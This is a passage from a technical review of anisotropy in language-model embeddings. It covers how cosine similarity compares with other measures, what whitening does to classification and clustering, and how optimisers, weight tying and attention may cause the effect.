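| SICK-R | 0.500 | +0.042 | 0.774 | +0.002 |
| STS16 | 0.510 | +0.064 | 0.810 | +0.001 |
| Quora | 0.396 | +0.043 | 0.593 | 0.000 |
| PAWS | 0.142 | +0.030 | 0.236 | 0.000 |
| SNLI | 0.089 | +0.062 | 0.458 | +0.002 |
| MultiNLI | 0.153 | +0.053 | 0.489 | −0.001 |

On the anisotropic encoders, the best of five measures improved on cosine similarity by an average of 0.055, or about 19% of the cosine score. GPT-2's gain of 59% raises this average, and the median encoder gained about 15%. Choosing the best measure after the fact slightly favours the alternatives, but the rank-based measure alone gained 0.053. Canberra distance gained 0.051 and Manhattan distance 0.028. On the well-spread encoders, no measure gave a usable gain.

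The share of variance in an encoder's most variable coordinate predicted its gain with a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2. Random-pair cosine was a weaker predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69. For example, random pairs in Multilingual-E5-large have an average cosine of 0.71, but its most variable coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance, and the alternatives did not help it. Dominant variance therefore hurt cosine similarity on these tests more than a mean offset did.

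Training does not fully explain the split. E5-Mistral had contrastive training but counts as anisotropic and benefited from the alternatives, while multilingual BERT had no contrastive training and did not benefit. Model size, pooling and vector length do not explain it either, and scaling all vectors to length 1 left the gains almost unchanged.

To test the cause more directly, Parupudi removed the top principal directions from each encoder's embeddings. On the anisotropic encoders, removing the top ten raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417 and shrank the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only about 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions held useful information. Dominant directions are therefore very likely why cosine falls behind, although removing them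 also removes anything else they encode.

The same numbers weaken the case for replacing cosine. On the anisotropic encoders, the best alternative measure averaged about 0.38 on unchanged vectors, less than the 0.417 that cosine reached after direction removal. Plain cosine averaged 0.602 on the well-spread encoders, so although changing the measure helps with a base model's vectors, choosing a better encoder helps far more.

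Another result suggests that alternatives to cosine may sometimes help trained models too. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proposes recos, a measure that reaches its maximum when two vectors' coordinates have the same order, whereas cosine requires the vectors to be proportional. Recos beat cosine on sentence similarity across 11 models, with the largest gains for models such as DPR, which is trained for retrieval, and CLIP, which matches images with captions. It too was tested on similarity ratings, so the advantage may not extend to finding documents.

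### Changing the measure or changing the vectors

An obvious objection is that standardisation changes the vectors, so its success hardly shows that the vectors were sound. The two descriptions are often equivalent. Any inner product can be written as xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix that weights the coordinates and their combinations. If M = LᵀL, then

xᵀMy = (Lx)·(Ly),

so a new inner product on the old vectors gives the same scores as the ordinary one on transformed vectors. Standardisation is the case where the vectors are centred and M has the values 1/σᵢ² on its diagonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes the same equivalence between an inner product adjusted for covariance and whitening. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) presents its method as a new inner product, which moves the angles between representations of 128 unrelated Wikidata entities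 to around 90 degrees, but a linear transformation of the vectors would give the same angles. For these methods, whether the vectors or the cosine are at fault is a matter of description, and no experiment on the scores can settle it.

The choice does affect the work of running a search index. A new inner product can leave the stored document vectors unchanged, because (x − μ)ᵀM(y − μ) equals q·y − q·μ, where q = M(x − μ). The system computes q once per query, takes its inner product with each stored document, subtracts the constant q·μ, and divides by the document's length under the new measure. The index needs only one new number per document, this length, whereas transforming the vectors means storing a new vector for each. With 768 dimensions, computing q takes at most about 590,000 multiplications, compared with 768 million for scanning a million documents. Trying several corrections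 therefore takes little extra computation. However, large systems usually avoid a full scan by grouping or linking neighbouring documents in advance, and they may have to rebuild those groups or links, since the neighbours change with the measure.

An ordinary index can handle the rank-based measure, even though the measure is not an inner product on the original vectors. If the system replaces each vector by its ranks, subtracts the average rank and scales the result to length 1, the cosine of two such vectors equals their rank correlation. The system must convert every document once, but, as Timkey and van Schijndel point out, the conversion needs no statistics from the collection, so the stored vectors stay valid as the collection changes.

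Manhattan and Canberra distances cannot be converted to inner products without changing the size of the vectors, so the index has to support them directly and cannot use fast matrix multiplication. A system can instead retrieve 1,000 candidates by cosine similarity and reorder them by Canberra distance. For 768-dimensional vectors, the reordering takes only 768,000 coordinate comparisons per query, but it cannot recover a relevant document that was not among the 1,000 candidates.

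## The view that anisotropy is harmless or useful

Some researchers think that anisotropy does little harm, or even that models need it, whereas those who correct embeddings, change the training loss or replace cosine similarity assume that it is an obstacle. The first group reasons that a model that has learned to tell kinds of text apart will place them far apart along a few directions. Those directions then hold most of the variance, so anisotropy can be a sign of learning. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the related idea that a model may in effect reduce the number of dimensions by concentrating its vectors along a few directions, which could help it generalise to new text.

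### Isotropy and tight clusters

In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh argue that vectors cannot be isotropic and also form well-defined clusters. They measure clusters with the silhouette score. If a is a vector's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

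The score approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart, so raising it means shrinking the distances within groups and stretching those between them. The variance along coordinate i, however, depends on every pair of vectors, whichever groups they belong to:

Vᵢ = (1/2N²) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)², summed over all pairs x and y.

Mickus and colleagues argue that isotropy requires large distances between all text vectors, including those of texts with the same label. Isotropy would then be compatible with clustering texts by label only if no two texts shared a label. They extend the argument to linear classifiers, which score a text by the inner product of its vector with one learned vector per class. If training can also move the text vectors, it ideally collapses each class to a single point, so training a classifier should make the vectors less isotropic.

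IsoScore depends only on the proportions between the variances, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that their argument ignores the denominator that accounts for this. When the denominator is included, the general claim is false, because four tight clusters centred at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) have equal variance on both axes and so are perfectly isotropic.

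The claim does hold in a narrower form, for classifiers with only a handful of labels. If k classes collapse to k points, their centred vectors span at most k − 1 directions, so the participation ratio cannot exceed k − 1 and IsoScore cannot exceed (k − 2)/(d − 1). In 768 dimensions, the IsoScore limit is 0 for two classes and about 0.016 for 14. With 769 or more classes, the limit no longer restricts the score, so the conflict need not arise in a search index that covers thousands of topics.

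To test their argument, Mickus and colleagues trained linear classifiers on four labelled datasets and let training adjust the vectors directly. The labels were the sentiment of film reviews, the logical relation between two sentences, parts of speech, and broad categories of word meaning. Over 1,000 updates, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell on all four datasets, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Eight more tasks with three sentence encoders gave correlations from −0.84 to −0.94. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. They do confirm that classifier training lowers isotropy, at least when every vector can move independently. A real model has less freedom because it must compute its vectors from text.

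Mickus and colleagues also considered the triplet loss, which only requires a text to be closer to a matching text than to a non-matching one. They found that this loss does not necessarily produce anisotropy. The contrastive loss used to train retrieval models has a similar requirement, so the conflict may not apply to those models.

### What whitening does to two classes

Evening out the variances can shrink the differences that separate classes. Suppose a collection has two equally common classes, centred at −3 and +3 on the first axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class on both axes. The first axis has a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from the distance between the classes and 1 from the spread within them. The second axis has a variance of 1. Whitening therefore divides the first coordinate by √10, or about 3.16, and leaves the second unchanged.

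| | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between class centres | 6 | 1.9 |
| Typical distance from own class centre | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Ratio of the two | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Error of the best linear classifier | 0.13% | 0.13% |

The last row assumes that each class has a normal distribution. Whitening doesn't reduce the performance of an ideal linear classifier, because the classifier can adjust its weights to cancel any invertible transformation of the vectors, as a language model's output matrix can. In the example, the classifier uses only the first axis, where whitening shrinks the gap between the classes and the spread within them by the same factor.

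Nearest-neighbour search has no weights to adjust. For example, before whitening, a query at (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.8 with document A from the same class at (3, −1), and −0.8 with document B from the other class at (−3, 1). After whitening, the cosine is −0.05 with A and 0.05 with B, so the document from the wrong class ranks first.

In two dimensions, a large collection would probably contain other documents of the right class even closer to the query, but this becomes much less likely in many dimensions. Suppose the vectors have 99 further axes, each with variance 1 and no information about the class. The squared distance from the query is then, on average, 36 greater for documents of the other class than for documents of the query's own class. Squared distances within a class have a standard deviation of about 28, so the class still makes a visible difference. Whitening reduces the gap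 to 3.6 but leaves the standard deviation at about 28.

Removing the top principal direction would be worse, because it would delete the only axis that separates the classes. Centring would change nothing here, since the mean is already zero. The argument from clusters therefore counts against evening out or deleting dominant directions, but not against removing a mean offset.

### Classification scores

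Whitening lowers classification scores in practice. In linear-classifier tests by Forooghi and colleagues, it reduced average accuracy for all eight models, for example from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA, from 84.5% to 77.3% for OpenAI's embeddings and from 81.7% to 77.6% for SBERT. They reached the same conclusion with five versions of whitening and several other kinds of classifier. On film reviews, whitening raised the IsoScore of LLaMA 2's embeddings from near 0 to almost 1 but lowered accuracy by 11 points.

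Whitening would not hurt an ideal linear classifier, so most of the damage probably comes from how real classifiers learn. Before whitening, the weak directions have small values, so a classifier needs large weights to use them, and training tends to reach such weights late or never. Whitening makes the weak directions as easy to use as the strong ones, so a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled examples can then fit noise. If this explanation is right, uneven variance protects a classifier from overfitting.

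Rudman and Eickhoff changed isotropy during training instead. Their method, I-STAR, fine-tunes a model with the loss

L = L_task + λ(1 − IsoScore*),

where the model computes IsoScore* from the token vectors of all its layers together. A positive λ raises isotropy and a negative one lowers it. They fine-tuned BERT and two of its smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks, with five runs for each setting.

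With a negative λ, scores were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, lower in five and equal in one. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and individual results ranged from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.2. Rudman and Eickhoff also tuned two settings that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, which gives I-STAR an advantage over the baseline. Their results across the whole range of λ are more persuasive, because scores tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on question answering, inference and sentence similarity.

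They also tested the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues on the last layer. It shifted the mean of the vectors but left IsoScore* at 0.007 or less on a sentiment task. Task scores were lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 combinations. So neither reducing the mean offset nor evening out the variances improved fine-tuning in these models. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* likewise found that several calibration methods did not significantly improve performance on downstream tasks.

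Rudman and Eickhoff connect their result to research outside language processing suggesting that anisotropy arises naturally from stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and helps networks generalise. But that research concerns anisotropy in the noise of the parameter updates, so it supports a claim about text vectors only by analogy. Their own experiments also have limited bearing on search. Even for sentence similarity, the model learned an output layer that predicted the rating, so no result depended on the cosine between two embeddings.

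### Clustering documents

Clustering is closer to search, because the standard algorithm, k-means, compares vectors by distance and learns no weights. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, used it to group documents from five collections, each with 2,225 to 12,000 documents in 3 to 14 known categories. They took embeddings from BERT and RoBERTa, using either the last layer or an average of all layers, and compared four versions:

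- the raw vectors
- the coordinates along the top ten principal directions
- the same ten coordinates after whitening
- the ten-dimensional output of UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep each document close to its original neighbours.

Ait-Saada and Nadif ran both ordinary k-means and a version that uses cosine similarity, and measured how well the groups matched the known categories. Whitening gave by far the most isotropic vectors and better groups than the raw vectors. UMAP gave better groups still, although its output was usually less isotropic than the raw vectors. The ten unwhitened coordinates were less isotropic than the raw vectors but gave groups that were about as good. Over all 80 combinations of model, layers, collection and version, the correlations between isotropy and the quality of the groups ranged from −0.15 to 0.07. They conclude that anisotropy has little effect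 on how well embeddings express the differences between documents.

The near-zero correlations are weak evidence for this. They pool collections of very different difficulty, which could hide an effect within any one collection. The isotropy measures (random-pair cosine and two based on the partition function) also depend on the mean offset, which does not affect ordinary k-means because shifting every vector by the same amount leaves all distances unchanged. UMAP's objective also depends only on distances, so the position of the origin in its output is arbitrary, and so is the average cosine. The experiment does show that a method can produce good clusters from vectors with a high average cosine.

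The success of whitening is compatible with the two-class example because the conditions were different. Ait-Saada and Nadif kept only ten directions, which left out most of the weak, noisy ones. Their data also had up to 14 categories, so the differences between classes span several directions, and whitening keeps the strongest of these from outweighing the rest.

Clusters may also explain part of the anisotropy measured over a whole collection. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces among the hidden representations of models such as BERT. They argue that the representations are isotropic within clusters. On this account, vectors within a cluster vary in many directions even if the vectors as a whole lie in a narrow cone.

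Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, tested whether vectors are isotropic within clusters. They divided the vectors of three models into clusters with k-means and centred each cluster. BERT and RoBERTa were then almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect the results differ because Cai and colleagues measured isotropy with cosine similarity. This is plausible, since the average cosine cannot reveal anisotropy in a centred cluster. The evidence for isotropy within clusters is therefore good for BERT and RoBERTa but poor for GPT-2.

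### Compression across layers and training

If anisotropy is a form of useful compression, it should develop as a model learns. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measured anisotropy as the top principal direction's share of the variance, after centring. This share was fairly even across the layers of encoders such as BERT, but in decoders, the text-generating models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, it was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. A summary from AIRI, one of the research institutes involved, puts the peak close to 1. Across training checkpoints of two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the share grew and then levelled off.

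This pattern fits the idea of useful compression, but massive activations could also produce it. By a rough calculation, a single first token with LLaMA2-7B's two largest values would account for about 93% of the total variance in a batch of 4,096 vectors. Massive activations also shrink in the last layers, which is consistent with the drop there. A share close to 1 in the middle layers may therefore reveal very little about how the other 4,095 vectors are spread.

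Razzhigaev and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a vector can move locally while staying within the collection. A few extreme vectors hardly affect this measure. For each vector, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the vectors locally fill m dimensions, the probability that this ratio is below r is

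P(r) = 1 − r^(−m).

Half of the ratios should then be below 2^(1/m), which is 1.07 for 10 dimensions and 1.014 for 50. Ratios closer to 1 give a higher estimated dimension.

In the Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama models, intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined, while the models kept improving. AIRI reports that the intrinsic dimension never exceeded 60, although the vectors have between 1,024 and 4,096 coordinates. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model first spreads information over many dimensions and then compresses it into concepts.

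Low intrinsic dimension does not require anisotropy, however. A circle is locally one-dimensional, yet points spread evenly around it have the same variance on both axes. The two properties may still be linked in practice, since raising isotropy with I-STAR also raised the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuned BERT models. Razzhigaev and colleagues leave open how either property affects performance on particular tasks.

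### Removing half the dimensions

People sometimes describe anisotropy as wasted space, reasoning that a model that uses its dimensions unevenly must have some to spare. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) deleted a random half of the coordinates from the embeddings of six contrastively trained models. They repeated this ten times and tested the shortened embeddings on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets.

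The models kept between 87% and nearly 100% of their nDCG@10 on retrieval, averaging about 95%, and between 95% and 98% of their classification performance. Contriever, a retrieval model, lost the most on retrieval. E5-Mistral, which has 4,096 dimensions, kept about 90% of its retrieval performance with only a tenth of its coordinates.

These results do not show that half the space is empty, because a random half of the terms in a cosine gives a good estimate of the whole sum even when every coordinate is used. For vectors with 1,024 coordinates of similar size, doubling the half-sum typically gives an error of about 1/√1024, or 0.03, even if the vectors are perfectly isotropic. The estimate is good because the information is spread over many coordinates.

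Takeshita and colleagues also tested directly whether anisotropy explains the result. They trained BERT and T5, another Google language model, contrastively and saved versions during training. The full embeddings became more isotropic and better at retrieval, but removing half their dimensions reduced performance by about the same proportion at every stage. This is evidence against the wasted-space explanation, although the test covers a narrow range of isotropy, since T5's IsoScore only rose from roughly 0.07 to 0.08.

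Their own explanation is that many coordinates make results worse, so random deletion removes harmful coordinates along with helpful ones. Deleting a single coordinate improved the average retrieval score for 595 of the 768 coordinates in MPNet and for 308 of the 1,024 in E5-large. Most of these changes were tiny, and many may be due to chance. More than 20% of MPNet's coordinates were harmful in five of the 13 retrieval datasets. If every coordinate had a 40% chance of being harmful in each dataset, independently of the others, about 22% would be harmful in exactly five.

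The evidence about rogue dimensions, the coordinates with extreme average values, was clearer. In five of the six models, deleting them had no more effect than deleting the same number of ordinary coordinates, so they were harmless for retrieval. The exception was E5-Mistral, whose nDCG@10 was 0.651 without its 32 rogue dimensions and 0.626 without 32 other coordinates.

Generating text can require dimensions that hardly matter for comparing texts. Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the final hidden representation in Llama 3.1 8B, along with the matching half of the output matrix. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 76% to 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve.

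### Tasks that depend on distance and ranking

Much of the case against anisotropy began with BERT's poor performance on sentence similarity, which depends on the order of cosine scores. Fuster Baggetto and Fresno (2022), in *Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings Not Being Semantic?*, dispute that anisotropy is the root cause. They tested the effect of removing each of four biases in BERT's vectors, which come from word frequency, splitting words into pieces, punctuation and capital letters. The biases affected both anisotropy and how well the vectors matched meaning, but did not fully explain either. If anisotropy and the poor match to meaning partly share a cause, the correlation between them overstates how much reducing anisotropy alone would help.

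Defenders of correction can point to anomaly detection, the task of finding texts that do not belong with the rest. Many detection algorithms flag a text if its embedding is far from those of normal texts. In *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026) adapted the MTEB benchmark's classification tasks to anomaly detection and found that a simple geometric correction of the embeddings significantly improved detection. They also found that models trained to judge similarity worked better with these algorithms, partly because of the geometry of their embeddings.

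A correction could help here. Suppose the embeddings of normal texts have a standard deviation of 10 on an axis that reflects length and 1 on an axis that reflects topic. An off-topic text of average length lies 6 units from the centre on the topic axis. Its typical distance from a normal text is 11.7, while two normal texts are typically 14.2 apart, so the off-topic text does not stand out. After whitening, these distances are 6.2 and 2. The data come from classification tasks, as in Forooghi and colleagues' work, but the detector has no trained weights that could compensate for poorly scaled axes.

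Mickus and colleagues similarly distinguish between tasks, noting that isotropy has mostly helped with graded judgements, such as sentence similarity, matching texts across languages, and retrieval. Clusters can make these tasks harder because cosine scores may jump from one cluster to the next. If a multilingual model groups its vectors by language, for example, an irrelevant English page can score higher for an English query than a relevant French one.

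Even in the two-class example, whitening could improve part of a search. If the classes are topics, the second axis might reflect which question a document answers. After whitening, a difference on the first axis counts a tenth as much in the squared distance, while a difference on the second counts the same as before. This makes the two topics harder to tell apart, but the right document within a topic easier to find. Search requires both, but classification accuracy measures only how well the topics are separated.

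## What causes anisotropy

Developers could prevent anisotropy with little harm to the model if it is an accident of training, but not necessarily if the model relies on it. The rare-token explanation concerns the token embedding matrix, while the explanations based on attention and gradient directions concern hidden representations. Search systems compare text embeddings, so a skewed matrix affects search only if the skew passes through the layers and remains after pooling and any contrastive training.

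### The push on rare tokens

The oldest explanation starts at the output layer. The model gives token i the score wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is the token's row in the output matrix and h is the final hidden representation. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

If the true next token is t, the loss is

L = −log p_t = −w_t·h + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h),

and its gradient with respect to row i is

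∂L/∂wᵢ = −(δᵢ − pᵢ)h,

where δᵢ is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. Training moves each row against its gradient. The true token's row moves towards h, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

A common token is often the correct next token, so training regularly pulls its row towards the contexts in which it occurs. A rare token seldom is, so training almost always pushes its row away from h. Gao and colleagues, who proposed the cosine penalty, concluded in 2019 that these pushes drive the rows of rare tokens in a common direction.

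The pushes on a rare token add up only if the hidden representations share a direction. If h averaged zero over the training text, the pushes would roughly cancel out. This explanation therefore assumes that the final hidden representations already have an offset, and describes how that offset carries over to the matrix.

In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) called this mechanism the common enemy effect, because all but one of the embedding matrix's rows move away from the same hidden state h. They showed that the resulting skew is mostly a shift shared by all the rows, since subtracting the mean row left the vectors close to isotropic.

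### Why the optimiser matters

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, pointed out that the common enemy effect cannot produce this shift by itself. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero:

−Σᵢ (δᵢ − pᵢ)h = −(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ)h = 0.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with predicted probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first is the true token. Plain gradient descent changes their output embedding rows by +0.5, −0.3, −0.15 and −0.05 times ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the hidden state. Three rows move away from h, but the four changes sum to zero, so the mean row stays the same. This is true at every training step, however rare some tokens are.

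Developers of language models seldom use plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, it changes the parameter by

−η m / √v.

At the first step, m is the gradient and v is its square, so the ratio is +1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. In the example, the true token's row moves one step towards h in every coordinate, and the other three rows each move one step away. The mean row therefore moves half a step away from h. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would move almost a full step away.

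Later in training, v depends on how often a token occurs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v repeatedly in three models and found it roughly proportional to token frequency, with a straight line explaining 85% of its variance on average. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its v is about 10,000 times smaller, so Adam takes a step about 100 times larger for the same gradient. The many small pushes on rare tokens then outweigh the pulls on common ones, and the whole matrix drifts.

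### Coupled Adam

Coupled Adam, a proposed remedy, replaces each token's second-moment estimate v with the average over the vocabulary. All rows of the output layer then have the same effective learning rate, so their updates again add up to zero. The rest of the model keeps ordinary Adam.

The table shows six pairs of models. The models in each pair differ only in whether they were trained with ordinary Adam (before the arrow) or Coupled Adam (after it). Every model uses one shared matrix for input and output. The relative mean length is the length of its mean row divided by the average row length, and accuracy is the average over seven language-understanding tests.

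| Model size | Training tokens | I(W) | Relative mean length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 20B | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 760M | 20B | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 38.5% → 39.2% |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.50 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.40 → 0.82 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 44.6% → 44.7% |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.06 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

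The optimiser clearly causes most of the offset in these matrices, but it affects accuracy much less. The smaller models had three training runs each, and their accuracy rose significantly in three of nine combinations of model and dataset size. The larger models had one run each, and their accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.0 points in the two shorter runs and rose by 0.1 and 0.2 points in the longer ones.

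A second experiment used plain gradient descent with momentum for the matrix. The mean did not move, as the theory also predicts for this case. After 20 billion tokens, the 125M model had a relative mean length of 0.02 and an I(W) of 0.98. Its matrix was the most isotropic, but its loss was 3.00, compared with 3.03 for ordinary Adam and 2.97 for Coupled Adam.

Changing the learning rate of the matrix gives even stronger evidence that its isotropy hardly matters for prediction. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did this in the 125M model by multiplying Coupled Adam's shared v by factors from 1/32 to 32. I(W) ranged from 0.01 to 0.97, but the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99 and accuracy between 34.8% and 35.3%. In the runs with the lowest I(W), the mean was still short relative to the rows, and I(W) was low because the rows had become very long.

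Coupled Adam improved the cosines between embedding rows far more than it improved accuracy. The correlation between these cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57 for the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, and from 0.54 to 0.67 for the 2.6B model trained on 210 billion tokens. But the comparison used the ordinary models' rows without centring them. Subtracting the mean would have removed the same offset without changing the optimizer, so it is unclear how much Coupled Adam improves on centring.

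A small offset also remained in the largest models. The proof covers only gradients from the output layer. A matrix shared between the input and output layers also receives gradients from its use at the input, and those need not add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that these input gradients cause the remaining offset, but they did not test this.

### What the offset does in the output matrix

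The offset has so little effect on accuracy because it adds the same amount, μ·h, to every token's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses this fact to propose an even simpler remedy, subtracting the mean row from the output matrix after every training step.

They aimed to prevent numerical failures. A long μ can make all the scores large, and computers round large numbers more coarsely. If one token has a score of 128.5 and ten others have 128, the first token's probability should be 0.142. If the computer rounds 128.5 down to 128, that probability falls to 0.091. Such errors can make training diverge, especially at high learning rates.

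The experiments covered models of 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates, both with a shared matrix and with separate ones. Each method's excess loss is how far the loss was above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest model with separate matrices, the excess was 0.41 without any remedy, 0.11 with z-loss (a widely used penalty on large scores), 0.07 with the scores capped directly, and 0.06 with centring. The difference between capping and centring is too small to show which works better.

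The offset in the output matrix is therefore an accident that developers can prevent with almost no drawback. An offset in the final hidden representations, however, can help a model predict text, even if it gives a search system no information about any particular text. If the average of these representations is h̄, it adds wᵢ·h̄ to the score of token i. This amount differs between tokens, so it can make common tokens more likely in every context. Macocco and colleagues found that outlier coordinates have this effect in most of the models they studied.

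### From the matrix to text embeddings

If the input and output matrices are separate, an offset in the output matrix cannot spread to the rest of the model through the gradients. The signal that the output layer sends back is

∂L/∂h = −(w_t − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ).

Adding the same vector to every row changes w_t and the weighted average by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. In exact arithmetic, the layers below would learn the same thing with or without the added vector.

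With a shared matrix, every token's input vector contains the offset μ, so the first layer receives vectors that already have a component in common. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, showed that the output layer largely determines what a shared matrix looks like. They compared two versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. After the best linear alignment, rows of the shared matrix had an average cosine of 0.72 with the corresponding rows of the separate output matrix, and 0.53 with those of the separate input matrix. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave a similar result (0.64 and 0.51).

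Anisotropy results from an imbalance between the input and output gradients early in training. In the version of OLMo with separate input and output matrices, the output rows changed more over the first 20,000 steps. Their average cosine similarity with their initial values fell to 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input rows. When Lopardo and colleagues scaled up the input gradients of a shared matrix, it became less like an output matrix. The output layer's drift could therefore plausibly affect the input embeddings of GPT-2 and other models with a shared matrix.

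How much word frequency contributes to anisotropy in hidden representations is less certain. The mean of the embedding matrix's rows weights each vocabulary item equally, but running text contains "the" thousands of times for each occurrence of a rare word. Even if the rows average zero, the vectors entering the first layer can therefore have a mean far from zero. The best causal evidence comes from Diehl Martinez and colleagues' syntactic smoothing, which reduced the average cosine similarity of hidden representations by less than half. Frequency therefore seems to explain only part of their anisotropy.

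Adam may also affect hidden representations more directly. Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training* hypothesises that Adam's separate scaling of each parameter interacts with the normalisation steps to produce rogue dimensions.

Pooling then magnifies whatever offset the last layer has. Suppose token vectors have an average squared length of 1, of which 0.3 comes from the mean offset, so random tokens have an average cosine of about 0.3. Averaging 20 tokens keeps the offset, but if the tokens vary independently around it, the remaining 0.7 shrinks to 0.7/20, or 0.035. The cosine between two such text embeddings is then about

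0.3 / (0.3 + 0.035) ≈ 0.90.

Averaging token vectors into a text embedding keeps their shared offset but cancels some of their variation, so the offset grows relative to the variation. Tokens in a real text resemble each other, so less of their variation cancels and the increase is smaller than it would be for independent tokens. Even so, a moderate offset in token vectors can become a large one in text embeddings without further training. Contrastive training may then remove the offset or, at a low temperature, leave much of it in place.

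### Attention as a possible cause

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot looked for anisotropy in models where rare tokens are an unlikely cause. They measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen hidden representations at every layer.

All the tested language models that read characters or bytes instead of word pieces had clearly raised cosine similarities between their representations in at least one layer. The models that also predict characters or bytes, such as ByT5, seemed even more anisotropic than those that predict words or word pieces. Since an alphabet of bytes leaves much less room for a long tail of rare items, these results are good evidence that rare tokens are not the only cause of anisotropy.

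Transformers trained on speech had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers also had high cosines in some layers, but ViT's were low throughout and MiT appeared to be isotropic. Both use attention, so the word "inherent" in the title is too strong. Most image models based on convolution, an older design without attention, were isotropic, although ResNet-50 was not. This comparison suggests that attention contributes to anisotropy, but convolutional networks also differ from transformers in other ways, and the researchers had to flatten their outputs into vectors before comparing them.

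Godey and colleagues also tested whether a mean offset explains the high cosines. They correlated each layer's average cosine with the length of its mean vector and found no significant relationship for several models, including GPT-2 and the speech model HuBERT. They took this as a sign that some anisotropy has another source. But when every vector is scaled to length 1, the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean vector, so a high average cosine always reflects an offset in direction. They did not scale the vectors this way before averaging, so differences in vector length between layers can hide the relationship.

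One experiment tested the architecture without training by feeding random token vectors, all shifted by the same vector b, into a single randomly initialised BERT layer. The average cosine similarity between vectors was slightly higher in the layer's output than in its input, whatever the length of b. This increase could add up over many layers. Liu and colleagues found that condensation in Olmo-3-7B was strongest before training, which also suggests that the architecture contributes to anisotropy.

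A longer b also made attention sharper, so each token focused on fewer others. Attention compares a query vector q, computed for the token that receives information, with a key vector k for each token that could supply it. Softmax turns the scores q·k into attention weights. Godey and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of a BERT model and found that the average query and average key moved along nearly the same line during training, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. The scores grew in magnitude and attention became sharper. They propose that training favours sharp attention and that this pushes the vectors away from the origin.

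The algebra supports only part of this explanation. Write each query as q̄ + a and each key as k̄ + c, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. The score is then

q·k = q̄·k̄ + a·k̄ + q̄·c + a·c.

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them, just as it cancels μ·h at the output. Aligning the two averages increases the magnitude of q̄·k̄ but doesn't change the attention weights. Only q̄·c can sharpen attention, by raising the scores of the same keys for every token.

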